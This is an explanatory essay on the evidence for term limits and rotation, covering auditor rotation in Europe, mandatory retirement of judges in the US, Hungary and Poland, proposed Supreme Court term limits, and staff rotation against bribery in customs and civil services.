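Italy has made listed companies change audit firms every nine years since 1975, and in 2006 it added a six-year limit for partners. Horton and colleagues followed 227 Italian companies from 2006 to 2012. The rules forced 150 changes of partner, and in 76 of these the audit firm changed too. Because every new firm also brings a new partner, the researchers could estimate what changing the firm adds to the effect of changing the partner.

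In years when a new partner took over, three measures of suspicious accounting were 26–36% lower than in other years. A new firm did not lower them further. Changes of firm had also made little difference before 2006, when Italy had no term limit for partners. Investors seemed to agree, because share prices followed reported profits more closely in years with a new partner and less closely when the firm changed as well. This last result is weaker, since it disappeared when the researchers compared the year of the change only with the year before.

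A new audit firm looks at different things from the old one. EU auditors must publish a list of *key audit matters*, the issues that needed most of their attention, such as the value of a struggling subsidiary. Federsel's *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* compared these lists from year to year in 6,103 annual reports from 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022. The topics changed considerably when a new firm took over and only slightly when a new partner did. It made little difference whether the law had required the switch. The new topics appeared only in the year of the switch, and the lists then became stable again.

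Federsel suggests that audit firms standardise their work so much that one partner's judgement makes little visible difference. Partners also tend to take over gradually, sometimes after shadowing their predecessor. A South African study that Federsel cites found the same difference between firms and partners.

These results could be consistent with the Italian ones, despite appearing to contradict them, because the studies measured different things. Federsel recorded where auditors looked, while Horton and colleagues measured how suspicious the final accounts were. A new firm might check a subsidiary that the old one ignored and miss a problem elsewhere that the old one would have recognised. A longer list of new topics is therefore evidence that the auditor examined new areas, but not that it found more errors.

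Changing partners may have worked in Italy only because the firm would eventually have to leave too. A partner who knows that a rival firm will soon inherit the files has a strong reason to leave them in good order. If that explains the Italian result, regulators elsewhere might not get the same benefit from limiting partners alone. Horton and colleagues could not test this explanation, because Italy has never had a limit for partners without one for firms.

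The United States has that arrangement, and the evidence there is mixed. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in a 2018 paper that Horton and colleagues discuss, found little sign that audits improved when a new partner took over. This fits the idea that partner rotation improves audits only when a new firm might also take over. But Laurion, Lawrence and Ryan found that American companies restated their accounts more often after a change of partner, which suggests that new partners catch their predecessors' errors. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

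### First-year mistakes

Critics of rotation say a new auditor is most likely to miss something in the first year. De Jong and colleagues examined this in the Netherlands, where many companies changed auditors early because they expected a national rotation law that never took effect. Of 114 listed companies, 74 changed audit firms at least once between 2012 and 2016.

De Jong and colleagues report a higher probability of errors in first-year audits, based on a survey of opinions, not a count of errors. Of the roughly 170 auditors, company staff, investors and regulators surveyed, 57% thought the risk of deficiencies was higher in the first year and 18% disagreed. Auditors of listed companies were less likely to agree than the other respondents, so self-interest is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers also checked the companies' annual reports for seven signs of a strict or troubled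 audit, such as a late report or a refusal to approve the accounts without reservation, and found no clear link between any of them and the auditor's first year.

The Italian figures also come from the first year under a new partner, when the accounts looked better. Older American studies cited by Horton and colleagues found more audit failures and lower quality in an auditor's early years, but they mostly concern companies that chose to change auditors. A company may do so because it is in financial trouble or because its auditor was too strict, and either could make the next few audits riskier, whoever does them.

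Lower fees are a better reason to worry about the first year. When Dutch companies in the main share index changed auditors, the median fee fell by 6.6%, while it rose by 0.9% at other listed companies. Audit firms seem to offer discounts to win prestigious clients. Yet 68% of the survey's respondents said a first-year audit costs the auditor more. A firm that earns less for a costlier audit may be tempted to spend fewer hours on it. At least one company used the change of auditor to cut the audit of its subsidiaries to the legal minimum.

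EU law tries to limit the loss of knowledge by making the outgoing firm prepare a handover file, and many respondents wanted the file to contain more. One pointed out that an elaborate handover is hard to reconcile with the aim of a fresh perspective. The old firm's list of risks can save the new firm weeks of work, but it can also lead it to look in the same places.

### The last years with a client

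Until 2006, Italian companies appointed an audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice. According to Horton and colleagues, a study by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found that auditors were more cautious about clients' accounts in the last three of the nine years than in the first six. This may be a beneficial final-term effect, since the firm no longer had a renewal to win, or it may be because the firm knew the client better by then. The study could not separate the two explanations.

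Evidence from other countries points the other way. Gipper and colleagues found that American audit partners spent fewer hours on a client in their last two years with it than in the previous three. In the Netherlands, De Jong and colleagues found that the odds of a company issuing a profit warning or writing down an asset were about a third as high in the old auditor's last year as in an ordinary year. They think departing auditors may have lost interest. However, the estimate for a new auditor's first year was almost the same and only just missed statistical significance, so the result is weak evidence about departing auditors in particular. It also rests on only 48 warnings and write-downs.

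Under Italy's current rules, an audit partner can serve a client for up to seven years and the firm for up to nine, so a partner who takes over after a full seven-year term has only two years left. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* that clients whose partner had the shorter term received worse audits. They had predicted this because such a partner has little time to benefit from learning about the client, receives only part of the predecessor's knowledge and faces little scrutiny from a successor.

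Regulators could avoid this by making the limits fit together. The Dutch limits of five years for a partner and ten for a firm allow two full partner terms, while the EU's default limits of seven and ten leave only three years for a second partner. An Italian audit firm could also split its nine years between two partners serving five and four years, since the seven-year partner limit is only a maximum.

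### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures, and a new auditor can change the list of key audit matters without changing abnormal accruals. National rules also differ. In Taiwan, two partners share responsibility for each audit and both must rotate, so results from there may not apply where one partner is in charge. The number of forced changes is also often small, and the 76 new firms in Italy may be too few to reveal a modest benefit.

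In American studies, companies that chose to keep the same auditor for many years tended to have better accounts. This doesn't necessarily count against rotation, because an auditor may find it easier to stay with an honest, well-run company. Economists faced the same problem when studying long-serving mayors.

In a laboratory experiment, the researchers decide who changes partners. IFAC, the international federation of accountancy bodies, describes a game in which some players act as auditors and others as managers, although the instructions use neutral terms. A cheap audit is the auditor's best choice if the manager reports cautiously and the worst if the manager reports aggressively. Aggressive reporting is the manager's best choice if the audit is cheap and the worst if it is thorough. According to Accountancy Age's *Mandatory audit rotation big threat to scepticism, say academics* (2015),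 a sceptical attitude improved audits when the auditor stayed with the same manager, but the benefit disappeared or reversed when auditors rotated. The game shows that rotation and scepticism can work against each other, but it leaves out the lawsuits, reputations and long personal relationships that affect real audits.

*Auditor rotation* (Cameran and Pettinicchio, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that forced changes of firm have limited or negative effects on quality and that changing partners may be a better compromise. Both reviewers worked on some of the Italian studies, so the review is not an independent check on them, but it is a fair reading of the evidence on accounts. It gives less support to the claim that changing firms does harm, and the evidence for that claim is also thin.

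### The same four firms

The EU also hoped that forced changes would help smaller audit firms compete. In 2011 the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had more than 85% of the market for auditing listed companies, banks and insurers in most member states. A company that must leave one of the four and buys consulting from another may have only two of them left to choose from, unless it ends the consulting contract.

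*Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* compares companies under the EU rule with three groups that the rule did not newly affect: unlisted companies in the EU, companies in the United States, and companies in Italy, which already had firm rotation. It finds that the rule reduced concentration little or not at all. In *A decade of EU audit reform*, Thomadakis (2025) reports that the number of auditors and audit firms has fallen significantly and that a few large firms still dominate. Rotation may not have caused that fall, but it has clearly not brought in many new competitors.

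Small firms have good reasons not to compete. Bidding is expensive, a failed audit can bring unlimited liability, and a multinational needs an auditor with offices in many countries. Grant Thornton stopped auditing large British companies in 2018 because it found the Big Four too hard to beat, and it left the Dutch market for listed companies a year later. Albuquerque said feedback suggested the EU rules had improved competition, but in the Dutch survey only 34% of respondents thought the rules helped smaller firms enter the market, and 45% disagreed.

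If the same four firms keep exchanging clients, a successor may also be less likely to expose its predecessor's failings. A firm that expects to hand its own files to a rival next year may hesitate to criticise that rival's work today. This is speculation, but Horton and colleagues recount a competition inquiry in 2000 that found large audit firms in Italy had colluded on fees.

The United States does not require companies to rotate audit firms. Even so, one company told the Securities and Exchange Commission's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, that existing independence rules left it no choice of auditor, according to *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026). Hohl is reviewing those rules and denies that he wants to weaken them. A term limit on audit firms would also rule out the incumbent each time it took effect.

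### Who objects to the cost?

The loudest objections to firm rotation come from the audit profession and its clients. PwC, which has an obvious interest in keeping its clients, warned American regulators in 2012 that rotation would lose knowledge, raise the risk of errors and increase companies' internal costs. CIMA, the British body for management accountants, wanted the EU to require regular tenders instead. Many of its members work for the companies that pay for audits, and those companies would rather not pay staff to explain their systems to a new auditor.

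The objections to mandatory rotation are still partly right. A new auditor has to learn the business, and the discounts in the Netherlands suggest that audit firms bear much of that cost, at least in the first year. This gives the firms a reason to oppose rotation, but it also creates a risk that they will audit less thoroughly. None of this evidence measures what companies spend on tenders and staff time, so nobody can say whether the rule costs more than it saves.

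Opposition also faded once the Dutch had tried mandatory rotation. Two-thirds of respondents to a Dutch survey, many of them auditors, favoured a maximum term. Around 70% said the EU rules made auditors less likely to become too familiar with clients, but only 39% thought the rules improved audit quality.

The EU has shown no interest in changing the limits. In September 2025 Albuquerque said there was no compelling case for far-reaching changes to the audit rules, and turned to the national regulators who supervise auditors. Only some of them can seize documents or take witness statements, and a few lack the experienced staff to inspect enough audits of banks and insurers. The Commission consulted on these problems in April 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee* (2026). Accountancy Europe had said in its *Audit update* (2025)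 that a legislative proposal was possible in the second half of the year. Better inspections would address a weakness that rotation does not, because a regulator who can read an auditor's files is a stronger deterrent than a rival who might see them.

### Letting the regulator choose

Even with strict rotation, a company chooses its next auditor and can look for a lenient one. South Korea, which required companies to change audit firms from 2006 to 2010, now limits that choice. Under a law that took effect in 2018, a listed company can generally choose its auditor for six years, after which the financial regulator assigns one for the next three. The regulator can also assign an auditor to a company that has broken accounting rules.

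The company still pays an assigned auditor, but the auditor cannot win or keep the job by pleasing the company. Assignment therefore addresses the conflict of interest more directly than a time limit does. The evidence on audit quality is unsettled. Horton and colleagues list earlier research on regulator-imposed changes in Korea among studies that reached inconsistent conclusions. A company that cannot refuse its auditor also has little power to bargain over the fee. Three years may be too short, because one respondent to the Dutch survey said that an auditor needs about that long to understand a client properly.

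## Judges who must retire

A company can pressure its auditor by threatening to hire another one. Many countries let judges serve for life or until a fixed age to stop governments from pressuring them in the same way. When American states introduced retirement ages, their supreme courts became more productive. Hungary and Poland already had a retirement age, and their governments lowered it, which removed many senior judges at once.

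### Retirement ages in American states

Seventeen states required the judges of their highest court to retire at a set age in 1947. By 1994, fourteen more had adopted a limit of 70, 72 or 75. Ash and MacLeod (2024), in *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved the Performance of US State Supreme Courts*, treated these changes as a natural experiment. Because the states acted in different years (Pennsylvania in 1968, Florida in 1972, Kansas in 1993), the researchers could compare courts with and without a limit over the same years. Economists took a similar approach to the Pendleton Act, which reached post offices at different times.

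Ash and MacLeod counted the opinions that each court published and how often later judges cited them with approval. Judges cite earlier opinions that help them decide a case, so frequent citation suggests that an opinion was useful, though not that it was right. In a 2022 draft of the paper, they estimated that approving citations rose by 25–30% over the eight years after a reform. The effect grew over time, peaking at about 37% in the seventh year. In the eight years before the reforms, these courts had followed the same trend as the others.

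The courts published more opinions, with no sign that they received more cases. Each opinion also seems to have received more citations, but that estimate is less precise. Citations from other states rose too, which is encouraging because judges there are free to ignore the opinion.

### Why age explains only part of the gain

Courts with a new retirement age had judges who were three to four years younger on average. Among judges on the same court in the same year, citations fell by about 1% for each extra year of age, so a court that became four years younger should gain about 4%. A more generous estimate takes account of the fact that the limits mostly affected the oldest judges, whose citations fall faster:

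5 years younger × 1.6% per year = 8%

That is still only a third of the 24% total gain that Ash and MacLeod use for this comparison. The gap may be smaller, because the margin of error for the total gain extends down to about 10%.

Part of the remainder may come from judges who return. In many states, a chief justice can invite retired judges back to hear some cases. A chief justice who picks the best of them keeps the court's strongest older judges and loses its weakest. Ash and MacLeod found some evidence for this. Judges who stayed to an older age tended to have more citations than their colleagues, and this advantage was larger in states with mandatory retirement.

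The younger judges seem to have contributed more. Ash and MacLeod followed the same judges before and after a reform and found that each judge's citations rose by roughly 17–22%, half to two-thirds of the gain for the whole court. Only their older colleagues had left, which suggests that the older judges had been holding them back.

The younger judges may have spent time helping older colleagues with their work. Or the courts may have shared out opinions equally, so that nobody wrote more than the slowest judge could manage. Judges of all ages wrote about the same number of opinions, which fits the second explanation. But everyone's output would also rise if a state modernised its courts in other ways at the same time. Ash and MacLeod still found the overall gain after adjusting for court spending and how states chose their judges, but they could not rule out every such change.

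This research measures performance, not capture. A judge who favours old friends or a party's donors can still write clear opinions that other courts cite. The research also gives little support to the idea that long service itself makes judges less productive, because years on the court made no clear difference to citations once Ash and MacLeod controlled for age. For output alone, the case for an age limit is therefore stronger than the case for a term limit.

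### Would individual reviews be better?

An age limit removes good judges along with bad ones. In March 2026 Hawaii's legislature was considering a constitutional amendment to raise the mandatory retirement age for judges from 70 to 75. Robert Kim, a court administrator who had to retire as a judge at 70, supported it on behalf of the state's courts. In *Testimony to the Thirty-Third Legislature, 2026 Regular Session*, he argued that performance evaluations and investigations of disability are "far more precise and effective tools" than an age threshold, and added that judicial vacancies were becoming hard to fill. According to Kim, fourteen states and the District of Columbia set the age above 70, and about seventeen states have no limit.

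Reviews are the better way to find a judge who can no longer do the job. They are less suited to dealing with the slow decline in Ash and MacLeod's data, since no panel would declare a judge unfit because their citations had fallen by 1% a year. Reviewers may also hesitate to tell a respected colleague to leave, while a retirement date set years in advance implies no criticism.

A more serious drawback is that reviews let whoever conducts them reward judges for favorable rulings. A chief justice who can invite retired judges back has some of this power too. Poland let its president decide which judges could continue, while Hawaii leaves the decision to commissions, which makes abuse harder.

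### Hungary in 2012

Hungarian judges could serve until 70 under a rule that dated from 1869. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the two-thirds majority it needed to write a new constitution. The new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012 and lowered the retirement age to 62. Judges who had already turned 62 had to leave by the end of June, and those who turned 62 during 2012 by the end of December.

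Halmai (2017), in *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges*, reports that around 274 judges were affected. The European Commission (2013) gives the same figure for judges and prosecutors together, so the number of judges may have been somewhat lower. Senior judges were affected most, and those who had to leave included 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges, six of the 20 county court presidents and four of the five appeal court presidents.

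Parliament had also suspended judicial appointments from mid-2011 until the new constitution took effect. This kept the president of the Supreme Court, András Baka, from filling senior posts and left them to a new administration. Baka had criticised the government's plans for the courts, but he was too young to be affected by the retirement age. The new constitution renamed the Supreme Court the Curia and, on that ground, ended his term three and a half years early. These measures make it hard to believe that the government was interested only in its judges' ages.

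Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down the new retirement age in July 2012 because the sudden change violated judicial independence. By then many of the judges had left, and the ruling did not automatically reinstate them.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled that November, in case C-286/12, that the law unlawfully discriminated by age. It did not address judicial independence. According to the Court's *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012), Hungary had two legitimate aims, to standardise retirement in the public sector and to make room for younger lawyers, but the law was a poor way to achieve either. Hungary lowered the age for judges by eight years almost at once, while it planned to raise the general pension age from 62 to 65 over eight years. The law would replace eight age groups of judges in 2012 and only one in 2013, so lawyers who qualified slightly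 later would find very few openings.

In 2013 Hungary passed a law to lower the retirement age for judges gradually to 65 by 2023. Judges who had lost their posts could return with back pay, take a year's salary as compensation, or go on a stand-by list. But former court presidents could get their old posts back only if they were still vacant, and most were not. Halmai reports that 164 judges sued and won, and that 56 of them returned at their own request.

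The European Court of Human Rights' *J.B. and Others v. Hungary* (2018) lists the choices of 81 claimants, some of whom may be among Halmai's 164. Of these 81, 52 took the money, 28 went back to work and one chose the stand-by list. The Hungarian government had told the EU court that hiring new judges would not affect anyone's chance of reinstatement, but this turned out to be untrue for the judges who had run courts. The government lost that case but kept most of the change in the courts' leadership.

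### Poland in 2018

In April 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65 and applied the new age to judges already on the court. The change immediately affected 27 of the 72 judges, including the court's president, whose six-year constitutional term had two years left.

A judge who wanted to stay past 65 could ask Poland's president for a three-year extension, and later for another. *The Polish legislation concerning the lowering of the retirement age of judges* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019) explains that the president did not have to follow any criteria or give reasons, and that nobody could challenge his decision in court. Judges approaching that age therefore had a reason to avoid displeasing him.

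Poland defended the law by arguing that it brought judges into line with other workers and that 17 of the 27 had joined the court when the retirement age was 65. It added that retired judges kept their title, their immunity and a proper income.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected these arguments in June 2019 in *Commission v Poland* (case C-619/18). The court noted that other Polish workers had a right to retire at the general age but no duty to do so. A government that wanted a younger court would also have had little reason to offer six-year extensions after lowering the age by only five years. The combination suggested that the aim was to remove some judges and keep others. Unlike the Hungarian ruling, this one rested on judicial independence. The court held that both the early retirements and the president's power over extensions broke EU law.

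Poland had already backed down. In October 2018 the EU court issued an interim order suspending the changes and told Poland not to appoint replacements. A month later Poland passed a law that reinstated the judges and treated their service as uninterrupted. Agence Europe's *European Commission closes successful rule of law case* (2021) reports that the Commission closed the case in December 2021. Niels Kirst of Dublin City University describes a second ruling, against a change to retirement ages in Poland's ordinary courts rather than its Supreme Court.

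The speed of the courts probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. The order against Poland came about three and a half months after the first judges were due to leave, and it stopped the government from filling their seats. In Hungary, other people already held many of the top posts when the rulings came.

### Who may change the retirement age?

The governments of Hungary and Poland shortened the time in office of the people meant to check them, whereas presidents who evade a term limit lengthen their own. Dixon and Landau discuss a safeguard for presidents, which is to apply a change only to future officeholders. It would work here too, because lawmakers who lower the retirement age only for future judges create no vacancies that they can fill themselves.

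Some American states exempted sitting judges from their new limits and others did not, so applying a limit to sitting judges does not prove a bad motive. EU law also allows a government to lower the retirement age for sitting judges if it has a legitimate aim and gives them enough time to adjust. Hungary's 2013 law provided that time by giving the oldest judges the longest notice.

Poland objected that a rule based on appointment date would give judges on the same court different retirement ages. That is slightly unfair, but it does much less harm than letting a government choose a third of a court. The larger drawback is that exempting a court's oldest judges delays any benefit for years. A gradual change is a reasonable compromise, provided that nobody can grant extensions to favoured judges.

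### Eighteen-year terms for the US Supreme Court

Justices of the US Supreme Court have no retirement age and can serve for life. The most common proposal for reform is a single term of 18 years, with the nine terms staggered so that one ends every two years. The length follows from the size of the court. If *N* justices each serve *T* years and leave at regular intervals, a seat becomes vacant every *T*/*N* years:

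| Term | Time between vacancies | Appointments in a four-year presidency | Seats filled by a two-term president |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 1 year | 4 | 8 of 9 |
| 12 years | 16 months | 3 | 6 of 9 |
| 18 years | 2 years | 2 | 4 of 9 |
| 36 years | 4 years | 1 | 2 of 9 |

Eighteen years is the shortest term that gives every president the same number of appointments without letting a two-term president choose a majority of the court.

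The number of Supreme Court justices a president appoints now depends on when justices die or decide to retire. Jimmy Carter appointed no justices in his single term, while Donald Trump appointed three in his first. Chilton, Epps and colleagues report in *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits* that Republicans held the presidency for 32 of the 52 years from 1969 to 2021 and made 15 of the 19 appointments, or 79%. With a vacancy every two years, they would have made 16 of 26, or 62%, which matches their share of the years in office.

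Chilton and colleagues simulated how five proposals for Supreme Court term limits would have worked between 1937 and 2020, using the actual presidents and Senates along with data on how long federal judges live. For 60% of that period, presidents of one party had appointed at least three-quarters of the justices. Each proposal would have cut that time by almost half, mainly because justices could not have timed their retirements to let a friendly president choose their successors.

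In the simulations, the length of the transition also depends on how the reform treats sitting justices. If a president starts making the new appointments at once, all nine seats follow the schedule after 16 years, because the eight appointments after the first come at two-year intervals. If the new terms begin only after the sitting justices have left, the change takes 52 years on average and up to 69. Exempting sitting judges, which would have protected those in Hungary and Poland, would therefore delay this reform for about two generations. Starting at once gives the current president an advantage. Congress could reduce that problem by choosing, before the next presidential election, a start date that falls after it, so that nobody knows who will benefit when the date is set.

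If a justice dies before the term ends, giving the successor a full 18-year term would upset the schedule. Some plans have the successor serve only the rest of the term, and others bring back a retired justice until the next regular appointment.

### Objections to 18-year terms

Alexander Hamilton, who opposed term limits for presidents, also defended permanent tenure for judges. He wrote that nothing else could contribute so much to their "firmness and independence". A justice with a fixed term may want a job afterwards and rule with a future employer or voters in mind. Chilton and colleagues take this effect seriously because a more evenly divided court would more often let a departing justice cast the deciding vote.

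The Cato Institute's *Why Supreme Court Term Limits Wouldn't Sacrifice Judicial Independence* suggests giving justices a seat for life on a federal appeals court after their 18 years. They would not need another job, although a justice who wanted to run for office still could.

Supporters also hope that regular vacancies will make confirmations less bitter. They may not, because in the simulations about 60% of new justices would join a court split five to four between the parties' appointees. The losing side would at least know that another seat was due in two years. But the schedule fails if the Senate refuses to vote, as it did with Barack Obama's nominee Merrick Garland in 2016. A complete plan needs a rule for that situation, and many proposals have none.

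More frequent turnover could also make the law less stable. The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Term Limits* argues that regular turnover would make the court better reflect public values. Critics might reply that a court should sometimes resist public opinion. Christopher Sundby and Suzanna Sherry simulated what 18-year terms would have meant for *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that protected abortion rights. Chilton and colleagues recount that the result depended largely on whether new justices cared more about precedent or about agreeing with the president who chose them. The simulations of the court's party balance cannot settle that question, because they count appointments, not votes in cases.

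The main obstacle is the constitution, which lets federal judges serve "during good Behaviour". Lawyers have long read that phrase as life tenure, and amending it would be as hard as repealing the two-term limit on presidents. Some reformers would instead pass an ordinary law that moves justices to other judicial work after 18 years. In the Washington Monthly, Chilton and Epps suggest that these justices could sit on lower courts or fill in for colleagues who step aside from a case. The justices might strike such a law down, and if they upheld it, a later Congress could change the length of the term with another ordinary law.

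Polls have found that between 60% and 78% of Americans favour limits on how long justices serve. Chilton, Epps and colleagues note in *The Empirical Case for Supreme Court Term Limits* that President Joe Biden endorsed the idea in 2024. As of December 2026, Congress has adopted none of the proposals, and the justices still serve for life.

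## Officials and inspectors moved from post to post

Rotated officials only change posts, whereas judges who reach the retirement age have to leave the court. Governments use rotation mainly for customs officers, police and inspectors, who would otherwise deal with the same businesses year after year. In laboratory games, rotation has cut corrupt decisions by up to two-thirds. There is less evidence from real administrations, and it is less encouraging, partly because networks of officials can survive the transfer of any one member, and partly because politicians and managers can abuse the power to move people.

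### Why bribery needs a lasting relationship

Courts don't enforce bribes, so if an importer pays a customs officer to undervalue a shipment, the officer can keep the money and charge the full duty anyway. The officer has a reason to deliver the favour only if the importer will come back with further bribes worth more than the effort and risk involved.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that delivering costs the officer 4, that each later deal would bring in a net 3, and that after every deal there is a probability d that the two will meet again. If the importer stops paying once the officer cheats, the later deals that the officer would lose by cheating are worth

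3d + 3d² + 3d³ + … = 3d / (1 − d)

The officer delivers if the later deals are worth at least 4, which requires d to be at least 4/7, or about 57%. Rotation lowers d. If d is 90%, the later deals are worth 27 and the officer delivers, but if d falls to 50%, they are worth only 3. The officer then keeps the bribe without delivering, and an importer who foresees this will not offer one.

Paying after the favour does not solve the problem, because the importer can then refuse to pay. But some corruption needs no long relationship. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, gives the example of bribery in the choice of Olympic host cities, where the same city and committee member are unlikely to deal with each other again. In experiments, people also often return a stranger's favour at their own expense.

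### Bribery games in the laboratory

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of federal staff in posts at risk of corruption. Abbink tested the idea at the University of Bonn with a game for 18 players, half of them "firms" and half "officials", although the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could pay a fee of 2 talers (the game's currency) to offer an official between 1 and 9 more. If the official accepted, Abbink tripled the amount, and there was a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned. The official then chose between two decisions, which paid these amounts before any bribe:

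| Decision | Firm | Official | Each of the 16 other players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Corrupt | 56 | 30 | −3 |

If the firm pays a bribe of 6 talers and the official makes the corrupt decision, each ends the round with 48 talers, 12 more than each would get honestly. The other players lose 48 talers between them. Making the corrupt decision costs the official 6 talers, so by the same reasoning as before, a lasting arrangement would hold if the chance of another deal were at least a third.

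Abbink paired firms and officials at random in every round and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which pairs stayed the same for all 30 rounds.

| | Same pairs throughout | New pairs every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Share of decisions that were corrupt | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Officials turned down bribes about as often in both versions, but with changing partners they were less likely to do what the firm had paid for, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts no bribery between fixed pairs, because everyone knew that the game would end after round 30. An official had no reason to deliver in that round, so a firm had no reason to pay. With no bribe to expect in round 30, the official had no reason to deliver in round 29 either, and so on back to the start. The fixed pairs bribed anyway, which suggests that a known leaving date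 may not be enough to stop people who have learned to trust each other.

In later experiments, rotation has mostly reduced bribery, but not always for the same reason. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour. As many firms offered bribes with rotation as without it, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer corrupt decisions. *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4, describes an experiment by Bühren in Germany and China. Rotation made officials in both countries less corrupt, but it discouraged bribe-payers less in China. Bühren attributes this to *guanxi*, strong social ties that lead people to expect favours in return, even from an official they hardly know.

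Many real checks involve more than two people. Under emissions trading, a factory saves money if it reports less pollution than it emits. An outside verifier, whom the factory usually chooses and pays, checks the report, and a government official may check it again. Shen, Betz and colleagues ran an experiment that modelled this as a game with three roles (*Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors*, 2020). Factories reported more truthfully, and verifiers concealed less, only when both the verifiers and the officials rotated. Rotating just one of them made no clear difference, perhaps because the factory still had a familiar partner. That finding is less certain for officials, because an earlier analysis of the experiment by Shen, Betz and Ortmann found some benefit from rotating them alone (*Can staff-rotation of verifiers and local regulators improve truthful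 reporting*, 2014).

No form of rotation changed how the officials behaved, and the payoffs may explain why. A check cost the official 18, but catching a false report earned the official the value of the hidden emissions. At the starting permit price of 6, the official made a profit by checking whenever the factory had hidden more than three units, whether or not the official knew the people involved.

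Rotation also leaves factories paying the auditors who inspect them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in India that changed environmental auditors' incentives rather than rotating the auditors. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. After the change, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

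### Customs officers

Customs services have many similar offices to rotate staff between, and officers at small border crossings often know the traders socially. In 2016, 13 of 20 countries told a G20 working group that they rotated customs staff, but U4 found very little research on whether this reduces corruption. Moldova moved 168 customs staff in the second half of 2002. After one office replaced 80% of its staff, it reportedly collected more in a week than it had in the previous month. In a Kenyan survey of 107 people working in customs, 70% agreed that rotation had increased revenue. Neither result is strong evidence, because the Moldovan figure covers one week at one office and comes from the administration that ordered the transfers, and the Kenyan survey measured opinion.

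A corrupt network can often adapt to rotation. Serbian customs rotated its officers during the 1990s, but their networks quickly moved to new border crossings. If a departing officer can introduce a trader to their replacement, the trader only needs to meet someone from the same network, not the same officer. Officers may also do favours for relatives and old friends, and those ties do not end with a transfer.

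Rotation can increase corruption by pushing importers towards brokers, who clear goods for them. In a model by the economist Bayar, which U4 describes, a broker stays in one place and spreads the cost of getting to know each new officer over many clients. If that cost is 10 and a corrupt deal saves 2 per shipment, an importer with three shipments would save only 6 and would not bother, but a broker with fifty would save 100. Rotation avoids this effect only if it is so frequent that the brokers give up too.

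Rotation also lets managers sell postings. Customs officers in Benin paid bribes to get lucrative posts, then took more bribes, partly to recover the money. Short postings make this worse, because an officer who pays $6,000 for a two-year posting has to take $3,000 a year to break even, compared with $1,000 a year for a six-year posting. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold organised crime groups a secret rotation schedule showing which officers would be working where.

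Customs services can instead assign each shipment at random to one of the officers in the same office. Suppose, as in the first example, that each later deal is worth 3 and there is a 90% chance that the importer will use the office again. With one officer, the later deals are worth 27 in total. With N officers, each later deal has a 1-in-N chance of involving the same officer, so the later deals are worth 27/N. With seven officers the value is about 3.9, just below the 4 it costs to deliver the favour. Officers don't have to relocate, and the office keeps its local knowledge. But random assignment will not work if the seven officers share their bribes.

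### Political transfers in India

Politicians in India cannot dismiss members of the Indian Administrative Service, the country's senior civil service, but they can transfer them. Iyer and Mani (2012) found in *Traveling Agents* that politicians control these officers by frequently moving them between more and less important posts. Highly skilled officers faced fewer political transfers. Others could get good posts because they shared a caste with the governing party's supporters, which gave them less reason to improve their skills.

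Transfers also rise in election years. Using monthly data, Iyer and Mani (2007) found in *Is There a Political Cycle in Bureaucrat Assignments?* that the rise came mostly from incoming governments reshuffling officers after the vote, not from incumbents trying to influence the result. The practice resembles the American spoils system, except that the officers keep their jobs. Large reshuffles continue. The research and advocacy group CUTS reports in *Governance Shuffle* that Rajasthan transferred 62 officers in June 2025, including 11 heads of district administrations, and argues that such reshuffles disrupt infrastructure, health and welfare projects.

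Frequent transfers may well keep Indian officers from growing close to local contractors, but they make officers more dependent on the politicians who decide their next post. A fixed schedule would reduce this dependence only if politicians could not choose where officers went. U4 describes a Turkish police officer who sought a false medical report to avoid a transfer that he saw as a political demotion. Romania abolished mandatory rotation for sensitive posts in 2016, partly because people associated it with punishment under communism.

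### Outsiders in Chinese provinces

China's emperors barred officials from serving in their home province and usually moved them every three years. The Communist Party still rotates senior officials between provinces, partly to fight corruption. Zeng's *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* tests whether outsiders are tougher on corrupt colleagues, using data on 31 provinces from 1998 to 2013. It counts officials as outsiders if they had spent more of their careers outside the province than in it. On average, outsiders held about 20% of the seats on the top Party committee in Shanghai and 62% in Hainan.

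Provinces with more outsiders did not discipline or investigate senior officials more often, and the data were precise enough to make a large effect on discipline unlikely. The Party disciplined an average of 4.5 senior officials per 10,000 public employees each year. Based on a calculation from Zeng's estimates, raising the share of outsiders by 25 percentage points would probably increase that figure by no more than about 5%.

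Enforcement depended more on Beijing. Provinces disciplined more officials in years when the Party's central disciplinary body published a longer annual statement of its plans. Provincial leaders may therefore have had too little discretion for their local ties to matter much. The result is also weak evidence of how corrupt the outsiders themselves were, because the number of officials punished depends on both the amount of corruption and the effort to find it.

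### Loan officers who expect a successor

Zeng also cites Herbert Kaufman's study of American forest rangers, who could hide malpractice from their superiors but not from their successors. A new ranger had good reason to report a predecessor's malpractice, to avoid being blamed for it later. Officials who expect this may admit to problems before they leave.

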